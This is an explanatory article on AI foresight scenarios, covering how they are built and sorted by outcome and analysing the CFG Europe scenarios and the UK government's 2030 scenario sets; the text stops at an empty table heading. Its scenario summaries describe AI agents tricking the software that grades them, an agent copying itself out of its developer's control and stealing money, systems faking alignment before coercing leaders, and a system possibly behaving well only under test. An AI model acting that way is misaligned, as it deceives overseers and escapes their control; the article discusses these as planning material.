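# Threat, redemption and mixed scenarios in foresight about artificial intelligence

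## What AI scenarios are and how they are sorted by outcome

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, written to help people think and plan. Governments, research institutes and independent forecasters have written many about artificial intelligence (AI). Some end with human extinction or permanent tyranny, some with cured diseases and general abundance, and others somewhere in between. Civil servants use them to find where their plans would fail. Researchers and campaigners also use them to persuade, since readers who can picture an outcome may be more willing to work towards it or against it.

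*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) calls "scenario" a basic but contested concept in futures studies that can mean a picture of a future state or the chain of events that leads to it. AI scenarios usually include both. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) adds that the situation in a scenario has to trace back to current events, trends and policies. A story about robot empires in the year 5000 would not qualify if it didn't explain how the world got there.

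### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A scenario is a story about what could happen. It has to be consistent and plausible enough to be worth preparing for, but nobody has to believe it will happen. Suppose a couple run a café beside a suburban railway station and have to decide whether to sign a ten-year lease. "There is a 70% chance that the station will have more passengers in 2030 than today" is a forecast. Somebody can count the passengers in 2030 and, over many such forecasts, check whether events the forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. A scenario might describe how employers called their staff back to the office, how the café's morning queue grew, how a coffee chain noticed the queue and opened across the road, and what the couple earned after that.

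The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a British manual for civil servants, explains why planners use stories instead of numerical forecasts. Most forecasting models project past trends forward, and an analyst can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get a high, a medium and a low result. But the model still assumes that the system as a whole works in a fixed way, so it becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs and the more the world changes. An extrapolation of ticket sales that served the café well enough in an ordinary year would have been of little use in the year when half the commuters began to work from home.

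A driver is anything that pushes events towards one outcome or another. The café has dozens, including rent, the number of commuters, competition and changing tastes in milk. Planners place each driver on a chart with two scales, how much it matters and how hard it is to predict. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* defines a "critical uncertainty" as a driver that is high on both. The rent matters a great deal, but the lease fixes it, so it is the same in every scenario. Tastes in milk are hard to predict but make little difference. The two critical uncertainties are whether the commuters come back and whether a chain opens opposite.

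Crossing those two gives four worlds, from a full station with no rival to an empty one with a rival. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) recommends this kind of matrix, and gives an example that crosses whether Britain leads or follows in innovation with whether nations are open or closed. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found 23 variations of scenario methods in eight categories. Planners with more than a few drivers can use morphological analysis, in which they list the possible values of every driver, form all the combinations and discard the inconsistent ones.

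Stress-testing means checking how a policy would perform in each of several scenarios. Once the couple have their four worlds, they can stress-test the lease. If it would ruin them in two of the four, they can see that a break clause is worth asking the landlord for, even without knowing which world is coming. Backcasting starts from a wanted future, such as owning the building in 2036, and works back to the steps that would lead there. The couple would need a deposit by 2033, and so a second source of income well before that. The British toolkit recommends backcasting to counter "present bias", the habit of planning outwards from today's constraints.

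### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a particular target. This division follows an older one into probable, possible and preferable futures. A single study can contain more than one type of scenario.

The predictive type is the disputed one. Börjeson and colleagues include it because many practitioners use the word "scenario" that way, but they acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were among the first to develop scenarios, would not have applied the word to anything predictive. Some AI stories are hard to classify because their writers present them as material for thought but also regard them as fairly close to a best guess. It is therefore unclear whether to judge them as forecasts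 or as planning tools.

An exploratory scenario starts from the present and traces where things could go. According to teaching material from Aalto University in Finland, a normative scenario works backwards from a desired end state, which makes backcasting its natural method. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, consider the exploratory type the best suited to assessing AI policy. They had 119 people in the European Union, including news consumers, technology developers and content creators, write short stories about generative AI and the news five years ahead. They asked participants only for risks and negative impacts, so the study was exploratory in method but one-sided in outcome. The gloom of the stories reflects those instructions and is not evidence of a gloomy future.

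Scenario writing began in military planning. In the 1950s Kahn, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, wrote accounts of possible wars as if people living in the future had written them. In France at about the same time, Gaston Berger developed normative scenarios as a guide for public policy. Pierre Wack took up the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil shock of 1973 led other large firms to try it by disrupting many long-range plans. Computer scientists began using scenarios in larger numbers much later. Barnett and colleagues searched ten years of the field's largest digital library and found 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. About two a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, then 11, 14 and 15 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the papers, all but one of which appeared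 in 2022 or later.

### Threat, redemption and mixed endings

Scenarios can also be sorted by how good or bad their outcomes are, and three classes are enough to begin with. A threat scenario ends in catastrophe, such as human extinction, permanent loss of control over AI or lasting tyranny. In a redemption scenario, or beneficial scenario, AI brings large and lasting benefit, usually after people have overcome some danger. A mixed scenario has serious gains and serious harms, or less change of either kind than people expected. These labels describe only how a scenario ends, and most foresight exercises use their own names. For example, the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment largely stop, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Those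 two names indicate how fast AI advances, but not whether the outcome is good.

Scenarios in the threat class can end in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describes a future by whether humans survive biologically, whether civilisation keeps its capacity, and whether people retain meaningful agency. In a world where people are healthy and well fed but no longer decide anything important, only agency has been lost. The paper separates these features because readers who grant that AI could plausibly do serious, large-scale harm can end up accepting, without further evidence, that it could wipe out humanity.

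"Mixed" is the loosest of the labels, since it covers both "good and bad together" and "little changes". The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes both kinds. In one scenario, businesses profit from AI, but automation disrupts the workforce and the public turns against it. In another, AI improves more slowly than many expected, and disappointed investors look for the next big development. A government facing the backlash would want help for displaced workers ready in advance, while one facing slow progress would worry more about public money spent on a technology that did not deliver.

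Surveys have the same problem. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced machine intelligence on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The middle option, "more or less neutral", got 17% across all respondents. We can't tell how much of that came from people who expected very little to happen and how much from people who expected enormous benefits and harms to cancel out.

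Mixed expectations are easily confused with the expectation of a mixed outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in which 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half of the net optimists put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and more than half of the net pessimists put at least 5% on an extremely good one. These respondents are unsure which outcome will occur, which is different from expecting a blend of good and bad. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance to paradise and a 50% chance to extinction gives no chance to a mixed outcome.

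### Good for whom?

The same ending can be good for some people and bad for others. The Government Office for Science gives its workshop leaders the example of "cutting red tape", which sounds liberating to some participants and like the loss of valuable safeguards to others. Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, wrote a scenario for students of space exploration in which more people than ever are materially well off and there are more multi-billionaires than ever, but a gigantic worldwide underclass has little or no work. Whether readers see this scenario as a redemption, a threat or a mixture depends a good deal on which of these groups they expect to belong to.

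*Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) sorts images of the future into four groups, none of them defined by whether the outcome is welcome. Dator collected the images from company plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and the last chapters of books, and concluded that almost all of them fit one of the four. In continued growth, the official view of nearly every modern government, the economy keeps expanding. In collapse, a breakdown or disaster leads to extinction or a lower stage of development. In discipline, people give up endless growth because they find it harmful or impossible to sustain, and they organize society around survival, fair distribution or a set of deeper values. In transformation, technology remakes life, including humans, and AI and robotics come first on Dator's list of technologies that could do this.

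The four differ in the type of change, and Dator insists that none of them is good or bad in itself. His workshops therefore leave the judgement to the participants, who make it at the end. In August 2006, more than 500 residents of Hawaii visited rooms representing four versions of the islands in 2050, spending 45 minutes in one future and 45 in another. In the standard form of the exercise, participants are told to accept the world they are in and work out how to live well there. Afterwards, they say how close it comes to the future they would prefer, and name five things to do now to bring about its desirable parts and five to prevent the rest. A threat or redemption label instead gives readers the author's judgement before they start reading.

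Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, applies the scheme to AI governance to avoid a simple choice between utopia and dystopia. One example of a discipline future is a city run by a benevolent, paternalistic AI that puts stability above its residents' freedom to choose. A transformation future could arise if AI agents began to collude in unplanned ways, leading to a society governed jointly by humans and machines. A writer could present either future as a warning or an ideal without changing its type.

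Two of Dator's claims are hard to accept as they stand. The first is that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, for which his essay gives no real argument. It makes more sense as a workshop rule, because it stops people from skipping the future they dislike; he reports that for most of his career clients did not want to discuss collapse at all. The second is that every disaster has winners as well as losers. This holds for recessions and most wars, but not for human extinction, which he classes as collapse and which would leave nobody to win. Sorting scenarios by outcome separates extinction from disasters that benefit some people, a difference his four types deliberately leave out.

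### The half pipe of doom

Sorting by outcome also has a drawback, because the two extremes are more exciting than the middle. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes the familiar extremes. In the good one, superintelligent machines (AI far beyond the best humans at almost every cognitive task) look after human interests and end disease and even ageing. In the bad one, a ruthless few hold power with robot armies and propaganda tailored to every individual, or a superintelligence with the wrong goals makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how all attention goes to these extremes. A half-pipe is a U-shaped ramp on which skateboarders ride from one edge to the other and spend very little time at the bottom. Endy coined the phrase for his own field, synthetic biology, where headlines swung between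 certain death and the solution to every problem in the world, as a blogger recalled in Scientific American's *Human Design*.

Avin wants researchers to map the "rich and complex space" between the poles, and explains why so few do. Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, extreme stories sell, and hardly anyone holds storytellers to account for misleading the public about technology. The tropes about AI also predate the technology, and the ideas of salvation and apocalypse predate those tropes.

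Avin's complaint is about how much attention extreme scenarios get, and it doesn't change how likely they are. The Scientific American blogger went further and called both kinds of hype equally implausible, but an extreme outcome can get too much attention and still be a real possibility. The median respondent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and few governments would ignore a risk that large. The complaint has most force against a set of scenarios that contains only the two extremes, because a planner who relies on it cannot test a policy against a backlash or a disappointing decade. The Government Office for Science expects most futures to combine appealing and disturbing features. If a workshop drifts towards either extreme, it suggests that the facilitator ask about the upside of a nightmare scenario or the downside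 of a dream scenario.

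## Five scenarios for Europe built from nine yes-or-no drivers

A planner who wants to consider futures between the two extremes needs a way to find them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used morphological analysis to build the five CFG scenarios mentioned above. Their study is a good worked example because CFG published the drivers, definitions and rules for discarding combinations, so anyone can redo part of the work.

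Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer, began developing the method in the 1930s, and some writers call the full grid of combinations a "Zwicky box", as *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017) notes. The café couple's two yes-or-no drivers gave four worlds. Each added driver doubles the number of worlds, so nine drivers give 2⁹ = 512. That is too many stories for anyone to read, so most of the work is ruling out combinations.

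### Choosing the nine drivers

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate drivers, chosen for "decision relevance", meaning that a change in the driver could alter a large decision, such as where billions in AI investment go. It then cut the list to nine, looking for drivers that were as independent of one another as possible and in the middle of the causal chain. It therefore dropped public backlash, which matters mainly by making other things more likely, such as a treaty, and job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

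Five of the nine concern the technology:

- whether AI agents can reliably carry out ordinary office tasks
- whether AI can automate AI research
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- whether anyone has a method of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) that still works when humans can no longer judge the system's output
- whether powerful open-weight models exist, which anyone can download and run

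The other four concern the competitors:

- whether the American lead over China is narrow
- whether one developer is clearly in front
- whether the American and Chinese governments escalate their rivalry
- whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement

CFG gave every driver a measurable definition. Automated AI research counts as "yes" if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way. Powerful open-weight models count as "yes" once the public can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Guardrails count as sufficient if they prevent misuse that would kill more than a million people, cause more than 100 billion in economic damage or change an election outcome by more than 3%.

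With definitions like these, people can check later whether the answer for each driver was yes or no. But very different worlds can get the same answer. In one of the finished scenarios, AI makes research 50% faster, which gets the same "no" as a world where AI doesn't help researchers at all. Under the guardrails driver, a pandemic that kills a million people counts the same as a 4% swing in an election.

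### From 512 combinations to 210

CFG then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, by checking pairs and triplets of drivers instead of whole scenarios. It published four rules but not how many combinations remained. The count below comes from applying those rules to all 512 combinations and is not CFG's own.

| Drivers | Possible combinations | Discarded | Left |
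|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research, US–China rivalry, alignment | 8 | Escalating rivalry without automated research; unsolved alignment without automated research | 5 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, safety agreement | 8 | A front-runner together with a narrow US lead and no agreement | 7 |
| Open-weight models, misuse guardrails | 4 | One pairing | 3 |
| Useful agents | 2 | None | 2 |

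The top row has five possible combinations. If AI has automated research, rivalry may or may not escalate and alignment may or may not be solved, which gives four. If it hasn't, the rules allow only one, in which rivalry doesn't escalate and alignment is solved. No rule connects one row of the table to another, so multiplying the counts for each row gives the total number of allowed combinations, 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The rules remove about three-fifths of the 512 combinations that nine yes-or-no drivers can form.

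Some of the rules need correcting before anyone can use them. CFG says the open-weight rule excludes powerful open-weight models "without large-scale misuse". But it lists the discarded pairing as open-weight models with *insufficient* guardrails, which is closer to the misuse case it wanted to keep. The explanation is probably right and the listed pairing a mistake, because one of the published endings is about that kind of misuse. Even the corrected pairing, open-weight models with sufficient guardrails, fits the explanation badly, because CFG defines the guardrails driver by closed models and biological design tools, not open-weight models. Either version removes one combination in four, so the total stays at 210.

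The narrow American lead has a similar problem. CFG's table of drivers defines it as less than one year, while the rule describes it as at least one year. The rule only makes sense with the table's definition, because an American developer can't be both a year ahead of everybody and less than a year ahead of China. The exception for a safety agreement fits this definition too, since the front-runner could then be an international project.

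Taken literally, the alignment rule would leave only slow-progress worlds in which somebody has solved alignment, yet neither of CFG's two slow-progress scenarios includes a solution. CFG's stated reason is that alignment matters less when AI can't automate research. So the rule is better understood as treating solved and unsolved alignment as one case when progress is slow than as ruling out the unsolved case. Both readings give the same number of combinations.

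The rule about rivalry is based on a guess that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. But in CFG's own arms-race story, the American president starts a secret state project after a demonstration of AI hacking, well before AI has taken over much of the research.

### From 210 to five

CFG's team relied on judgement to narrow down the 210 combinations. It looked for clusters that told "qualitatively distinct" stories and decided which of them the set had to include. It expected readers to manage about ten stories at most. If changing a driver within a cluster didn't change what a policymaker would need to decide, the team didn't give that variation its own story.

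In the arms-race cluster, 12 of the 210 combinations share one storyline. CFG fixed automated research and the narrow American lead at "yes" and the safety agreement at "no", with rivalry escalating. The rules then exclude a clear front-runner. That leaves two possible values for alignment, two for useful agents, and three allowed combinations of open weights and guardrails. CFG treated whether anyone has solved alignment as a secondary detail here, so the five scenarios include no ending in which a state races ahead and loses control of its own AI.

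More orthodox users of the method discard combinations only for inconsistency. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible futures for human technology, scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and eliminated 8 of 20 pairs. The researchers had a language model argue for and against each pair, then made the decisions themselves. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, likewise describes using a consistency score to decide whether a combination qualifies as a scenario. CFG also excluded combinations for lack of relevance, and two of its four rules depend on this criterion. It acknowledges this, calling its approach "blended and pragmatic" and not necessarily one that others could replicate.

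Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. It had first assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict, but added a long, hostile stand-off after experts argued that countries might behave more cautiously. Two of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, belonged to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* the same year. CFG also used *AI 2027* to set upper limits on computing power, so agreement between CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* is not independent confirmation.

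The finished study has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG places them on a chart of how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, though it admits it did not define either scale precisely. It also added graphs of computing power and research automation for each scenario. The graphs make the scenarios easier to compare but don't test them, because CFG derived the numbers largely from the stories. For example, it assumed that the largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

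### Ten endings

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose patience. In early 2027 FrontierAI, a fictional American company, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In "A bright winter" the run disappoints and AI shares crash, but by 2029 AI is a cheap, ordinary tool that most people have had time to get used to. This is a fairly comfortable mixed ending of the "less change than expected" kind. In the worse ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and the plateau ends. A competitor releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments. This ending is also mixed, because better defences restore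 some order but require constant vigilance.

In Big AI, agents are more capable and can handle projects lasting several hours, but they still need supervision. Five American companies control the chips, the cloud services and the customers, and the US government restricts large open-weight models. The outcome for Europe depends on whether it has an alternative. In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model, and growth picks up modestly while many office workers struggle. In "Silicon blackmail", Europe has nothing to switch to. The American companies hint that they will leave unless the EU weakens its rules, and when the European Commission refuses, they begin to suspend their services. Both endings are mixed, although the second looks much more threatening to European policymakers than to American investors.

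The turning point in Diplomacy comes when an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and cryptocurrency theft. The shock brings governments together, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but not from building them. In "Licensed utopia", a redemption ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, an international treaty licenses and taxes developers, and the world economy grows by 7% a year, though a few licensed companies hold a great deal of power. In "Unstable pause", developers adopt systems whose reasoning humans can't read, safety research falls behind, and in 2031 both governments start using the restricted models in secure government projects. This ending counts as mixed only because the story stops before the consequences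 arrive.

In "Arms race", the United States and China each merge their leading AI companies into state projects, and China steals American models. China then proposes a pause on military AI, tied to its plans for Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot reliably verify one. In "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan in 2028, automated weapons retaliate within seconds, and each side bombs the other's data centres. This is a threat ending, although the text ends before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. "Multipolar world" replaces the invasion with a blockade and a nuclear stand-off, after which the EU monitors both sides. There is no war, but governments heavily restrict commercial AI and people live with recurring crises, so the ending is mixed.

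Take-off is the fastest scenario, and it has two endings. AI systems almost fully automate their own research in 2028, and by 2030 they run whole organisations while humans approve their recommendations. In "The cognitive revolution", the systems mostly continue to serve human welfare, material scarcity disappears, and humanity slows down to consider what it wants. CFG presents this as a redemption, which fits if the test is material welfare, although people have lost much of their say. "Loss of control" is clearly a threat. Most of the advanced systems were only pretending to share human goals. They kill or coerce political leaders and build a common successor, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain, well cared for in zones they may not leave. The two endings share every event up to early 2030, including some researchers' suspicion that the models are faking good behaviour, so nobody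 in the story could have known which ending was coming.

That makes two threats, two redemptions and six mixed endings, so the set includes the middle ground that Avin found missing. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. Six mixed endings out of ten therefore doesn't mean that a mixed future has a 60% chance.

### The missing open-weight future

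The most debatable step in the study is CFG's decision to leave out a future in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG left it out because it thought misuse mattered more to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it considered that future unlikely. There is a good case for this choice, since a government has to prepare in advance for a wave of automated attacks but needs no emergency plan for widely available models that nobody abuses on a large scale.

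Stress-testing a restriction against CFG's endings would show much more about what it would prevent than about the harm it would do. Suppose a government is considering a ban on releasing models above CFG's threshold of 10²⁷ operations. In "Decentralised mayhem" and Take-off, an effective ban could prevent serious attacks. In the missing future, it would take useful models away from hospitals, small companies and researchers who were doing no harm, and leave them dependent on a few suppliers.

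The omission is only partial. "The agent economy" includes slightly inferior open models that give users an alternative to the American companies, and no disaster follows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) doesn't say how much computing power went into training them, so they may or may not count as "powerful". The open models in "A bright winter" are mostly older or smaller. Still, CFG's notes on current trends call the competitiveness of open-weight models "a central uncertainty", which makes it an odd topic to cut for space. One more ending, in which strong open models spread and defences hold, would have fixed most of the problem.

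CFG's policy advice also emphasizes misuse. For CFG's 2026 follow-up, *AI Preparedness*, evaluators narrowed more than 40 policy options for Europe to 20, partly by judging how well each would perform across the five scenarios. They rated research on hardening AI models against misuse as critical in Plateau, "where open-weight models proliferate and misuse risks scale". That rating reflects only one of Plateau's two endings. In the other, "A bright winter", open models spread without great harm. CFG wants the hardening research partly so that Europe can keep using open models safely, since European governments can host and modify them under their own laws.

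The way CFG selected its scenarios also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. CFG's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, reports significant transformation "across all scenarios examined". But CFG chose those scenarios for their relevance to high-stakes decisions, so it was unlikely to include a future in which little changes. CFG separately argues that existing AI could already change society if enough people used it. That may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the five scenarios.

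### What events have overtaken

CFG stopped updating the stories in April 2025, and some near-term details have not held up. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026 because developers lack data and money. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. A plateau could still come later, so a government might reasonably test its plans against the scenario, but it would have to use later dates and start from much more capable AI.

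In the Big AI scenario, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, and the leading American open-weight company keeps its best models to itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. But on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. By CFG's definition, that points to a narrow American lead.

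CFG had expected a shortage of chips to hold Chinese developers back, but a shortage can also give them a reason to release their models openly. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed the computing capacity of its developer, Moonshot AI, within days of its launch in July 2026. Moonshot still planned to release the weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. In its background notes, CFG also judged open-weight developers less likely to stay near the frontier if progress was fast. The Take-off story, in which a Chinese open-weight company keeps pace with the Americans, looks closer to events on this point.

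These models also expose a weakness in the 10²⁷ threshold. CFG estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so developers need less and less computing power to reach a given ability. An open-weight model could match a recent frontier model and still count as "no" because training it took less computing power than the threshold. A threshold based on what a model can do would have stayed useful for longer.

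The loss of access in "Silicon blackmail" also has a real counterpart. In the story, American companies begin to suspend their European services in 2028 after a dispute over regulation. Tech Policy Press reported that in 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the country. A European plan that dealt only with pressure from companies would not have covered that order.

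## The British government's scenarios for 2030

The British government has written two sets of scenarios, each with five stories about how AI could develop by 2030. Both sets come from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which also published the foresight manual described earlier.

GO-Science made the first set of scenarios quickly in 2023, in time for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. GO-Science replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026. The titles are easy to confuse, so "the 2023 set" and "the 2026 set" are clearer names.

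### Thirty-two combinations and a vote

GO-Science developed its 2023 scenarios using morphological analysis, as CFG did, but on a smaller scale. It collected 27 uncertainties from reading and workshops and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each group, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For access, one outcome is that big technology companies control AI through online services, and the other is that start-ups and open-source developers build models that people can run on their own machines. Two outcomes for each of the five groups give 32 combinations.

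GO-Science tested every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted, which helped GO-Science pick five that were interesting and different enough from one another to use. Over 70 experts contributed to the project, including Avin, who complained about the neglected middle ground, and several people from Google DeepMind, among them its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. CFG, by contrast, had excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. Either choice is defensible, since developers know a lot about what is coming but also have a commercial interest in what governments expect.

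The two-valued axes were only a device for narrowing the field. For the finished scenarios, GO-Science used a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| 2023 set | Capability | Use | Safety | Access | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
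| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, open-source developers link several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The big companies take a few weeks to catch up. Academics use the new tools to make medical discoveries, while others use them to attack public services. By 2030, the intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons. The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario has many weaker systems, some from authoritarian states, and the authorities cannot keep up with the cloned voices and automated fraud.

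"AI Disrupts the Workforce", the backlash scenario, scores 5 for safety despite the job losses, because the systems do what their operators expect. In "AI Disappoints", the slow-progress scenario, investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing after a brief financial crisis.

Advanced AI on a Knife Edge is the hardest scenario to classify. A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans at most cognitive tasks. The economy grows, medicine advances and some employers shorten the working week. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it would behave as well if it hadn't noticed that they were testing it. Some researchers fear that it could improve itself beyond anyone's control. GO-Science thought this scenario had the greatest potential for both benefit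 and catastrophe. Its safety score of 4 is odd given these fears, and makes sense only as a record of what the checks found.

None of the five reaches a catastrophe by 2030, so all of them count as mixed, although two come close to the edge.

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science recommends stronger cooperation, which it says would help in every scenario. That may well be right, but the set has no cooperative world to compare the others with. Like CFG's set, it also has no future with strong open models and little misuse. The two open worlds score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three closed ones score 4 or 5.

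### Leaving out the government's own policies

GO-Science wrote the 2023 scenarios "policy off", meaning that the British government takes no new action in any of them. It did this so that civil servants can test a new regulation in a world where it doesn't exist yet.

The scenarios assume that the government does nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so GO-Science deliberately included no largely favourable scenario. It acknowledged that this made all five scenarios "challenging", and that the assumption of inaction was implausible.

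A policy-off set can show where a country is vulnerable, but not what good policy would achieve. Suppose the café couple kept their four stories simple by never changing the menu, prices or opening hours. They would learn that the café fails when commuters stay at home, but not whether opening in the evenings would save it. To see what a policy does, you need to compare the same world with and without it. A policy-off set describes only the world without the policy, so workshop participants have to imagine the other, and some of them may have designed the policy they are testing.

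For the same reason, the grim tone of the 2023 set isn't evidence that Britain is heading for trouble without new laws. The experts' belief that intervention was necessary helped determine which stories GO-Science wrote, so the stories can illustrate that belief but not confirm it.

### A positive vision without a story

GO-Science put most of the benefits in a separate "vision of a positive AI future". In it, workers are more productive, teachers can adapt lessons to each pupil, and AI speeds up the search for drugs and for materials that would help with climate change. Driverless cars make the roads safer and free up parking spaces. The vision lists benefits by sector rather than presenting a scenario, because it has no chain of events leading from the present to 2030.

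GO-Science recommends that governments work out the chain of events themselves by backcasting. A team first writes a short account of the 2030 it wants. It can invent a new scenario, which suits a broad national strategy, or rewrite the five existing ones, changing only the parts that Britain can influence. The second approach is more modest, since Britain alone will not decide how capable AI becomes or which companies dominate the market.

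A team that wanted every hospital to have safe diagnostic AI in 2030 might need approved systems and trained staff by 2027, so a training programme would have to start well before then. The team would then link the steps that depend on one another and separate those the government can take itself from those it can only influence others to take.

Backcasting is not much help until people agree on the future they want. GO-Science found some goals that looked good in every scenario, such as better AI skills, less biased systems and safety measures that are harder to get around. It expected disagreement on other points, including how open the most powerful models should be, how fast development should go and who should benefit.

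The late publication added to the problem. GO-Science's template for backcasting has a column for 2025, and each scenario lists "turning points" in that year. In AI Disappoints, investors flee in 2025, but outside funding for AI companies actually grew by more than 200% that year, according to figures GO-Science cites in its later report.

### What 32 members of the public thought

GO-Science also wanted to know how ordinary people would react to the 2023 scenarios. With support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, it hired the research company Thinks, which recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions. Each person attended one workshop in person and then another online.

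In the first workshop, participants discussed how much they cared about safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation. They then went through the five scenarios and reconsidered their priorities. Facilitators told them that the scenarios were deliberately gloomy and that better futures were possible. In the second workshop, participants reviewed the researchers' summary of what they had said, ranked the risks and opportunities, and discussed who should act on them.

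The participants agreed that safety should never be sacrificed for greater capability. They could readily picture risks such as unemployment and more sophisticated crime, but found the main opportunities harder to grasp or value. Part of this must be due to the gloomy scenarios, much as the instructions shaped the stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected. But GO-Science reports that the participants expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios.

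The 32 members of the public liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. "This is more 'society is still here, and jobs are still here'", one of them said. The same scenario is a setback for the government, which hopes AI will end years of weak productivity growth. The group was too small to represent the country, and GO-Science called for a larger exercise. But the result shows that officials and members of the public may classify the same scenario differently.

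### The 2026 set

By 2026, parts of the 2023 scenarios looked dated. In AI Disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks. According to measurements by the research organisation METR, cited by GO-Science, leading models could already complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours by February 2026, with a success rate of around 50%. In March 2024, the equivalent task length was about four minutes.

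GO-Science worked on the update with two other parts of the British government, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It rewrote all the narratives but kept the policy-off rule and most of the structure. There are now six critical uncertainties:

- capability: how quickly AI improves, and whether shortages of data or computing power hold it back
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and how open and affordable their models are
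- security: whether AI stays under control and how far criminals and hostile states can exploit it
- adoption: how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement: whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them
- global cooperation: whether countries agree on common standards or drift towards conflict

GO-Science previously treated labour displacement as part of adoption, but now treats it separately. A country can use AI heavily without putting large numbers of people out of work.

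Each scenario follows one of three technological trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

| 2026 set | Progress | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
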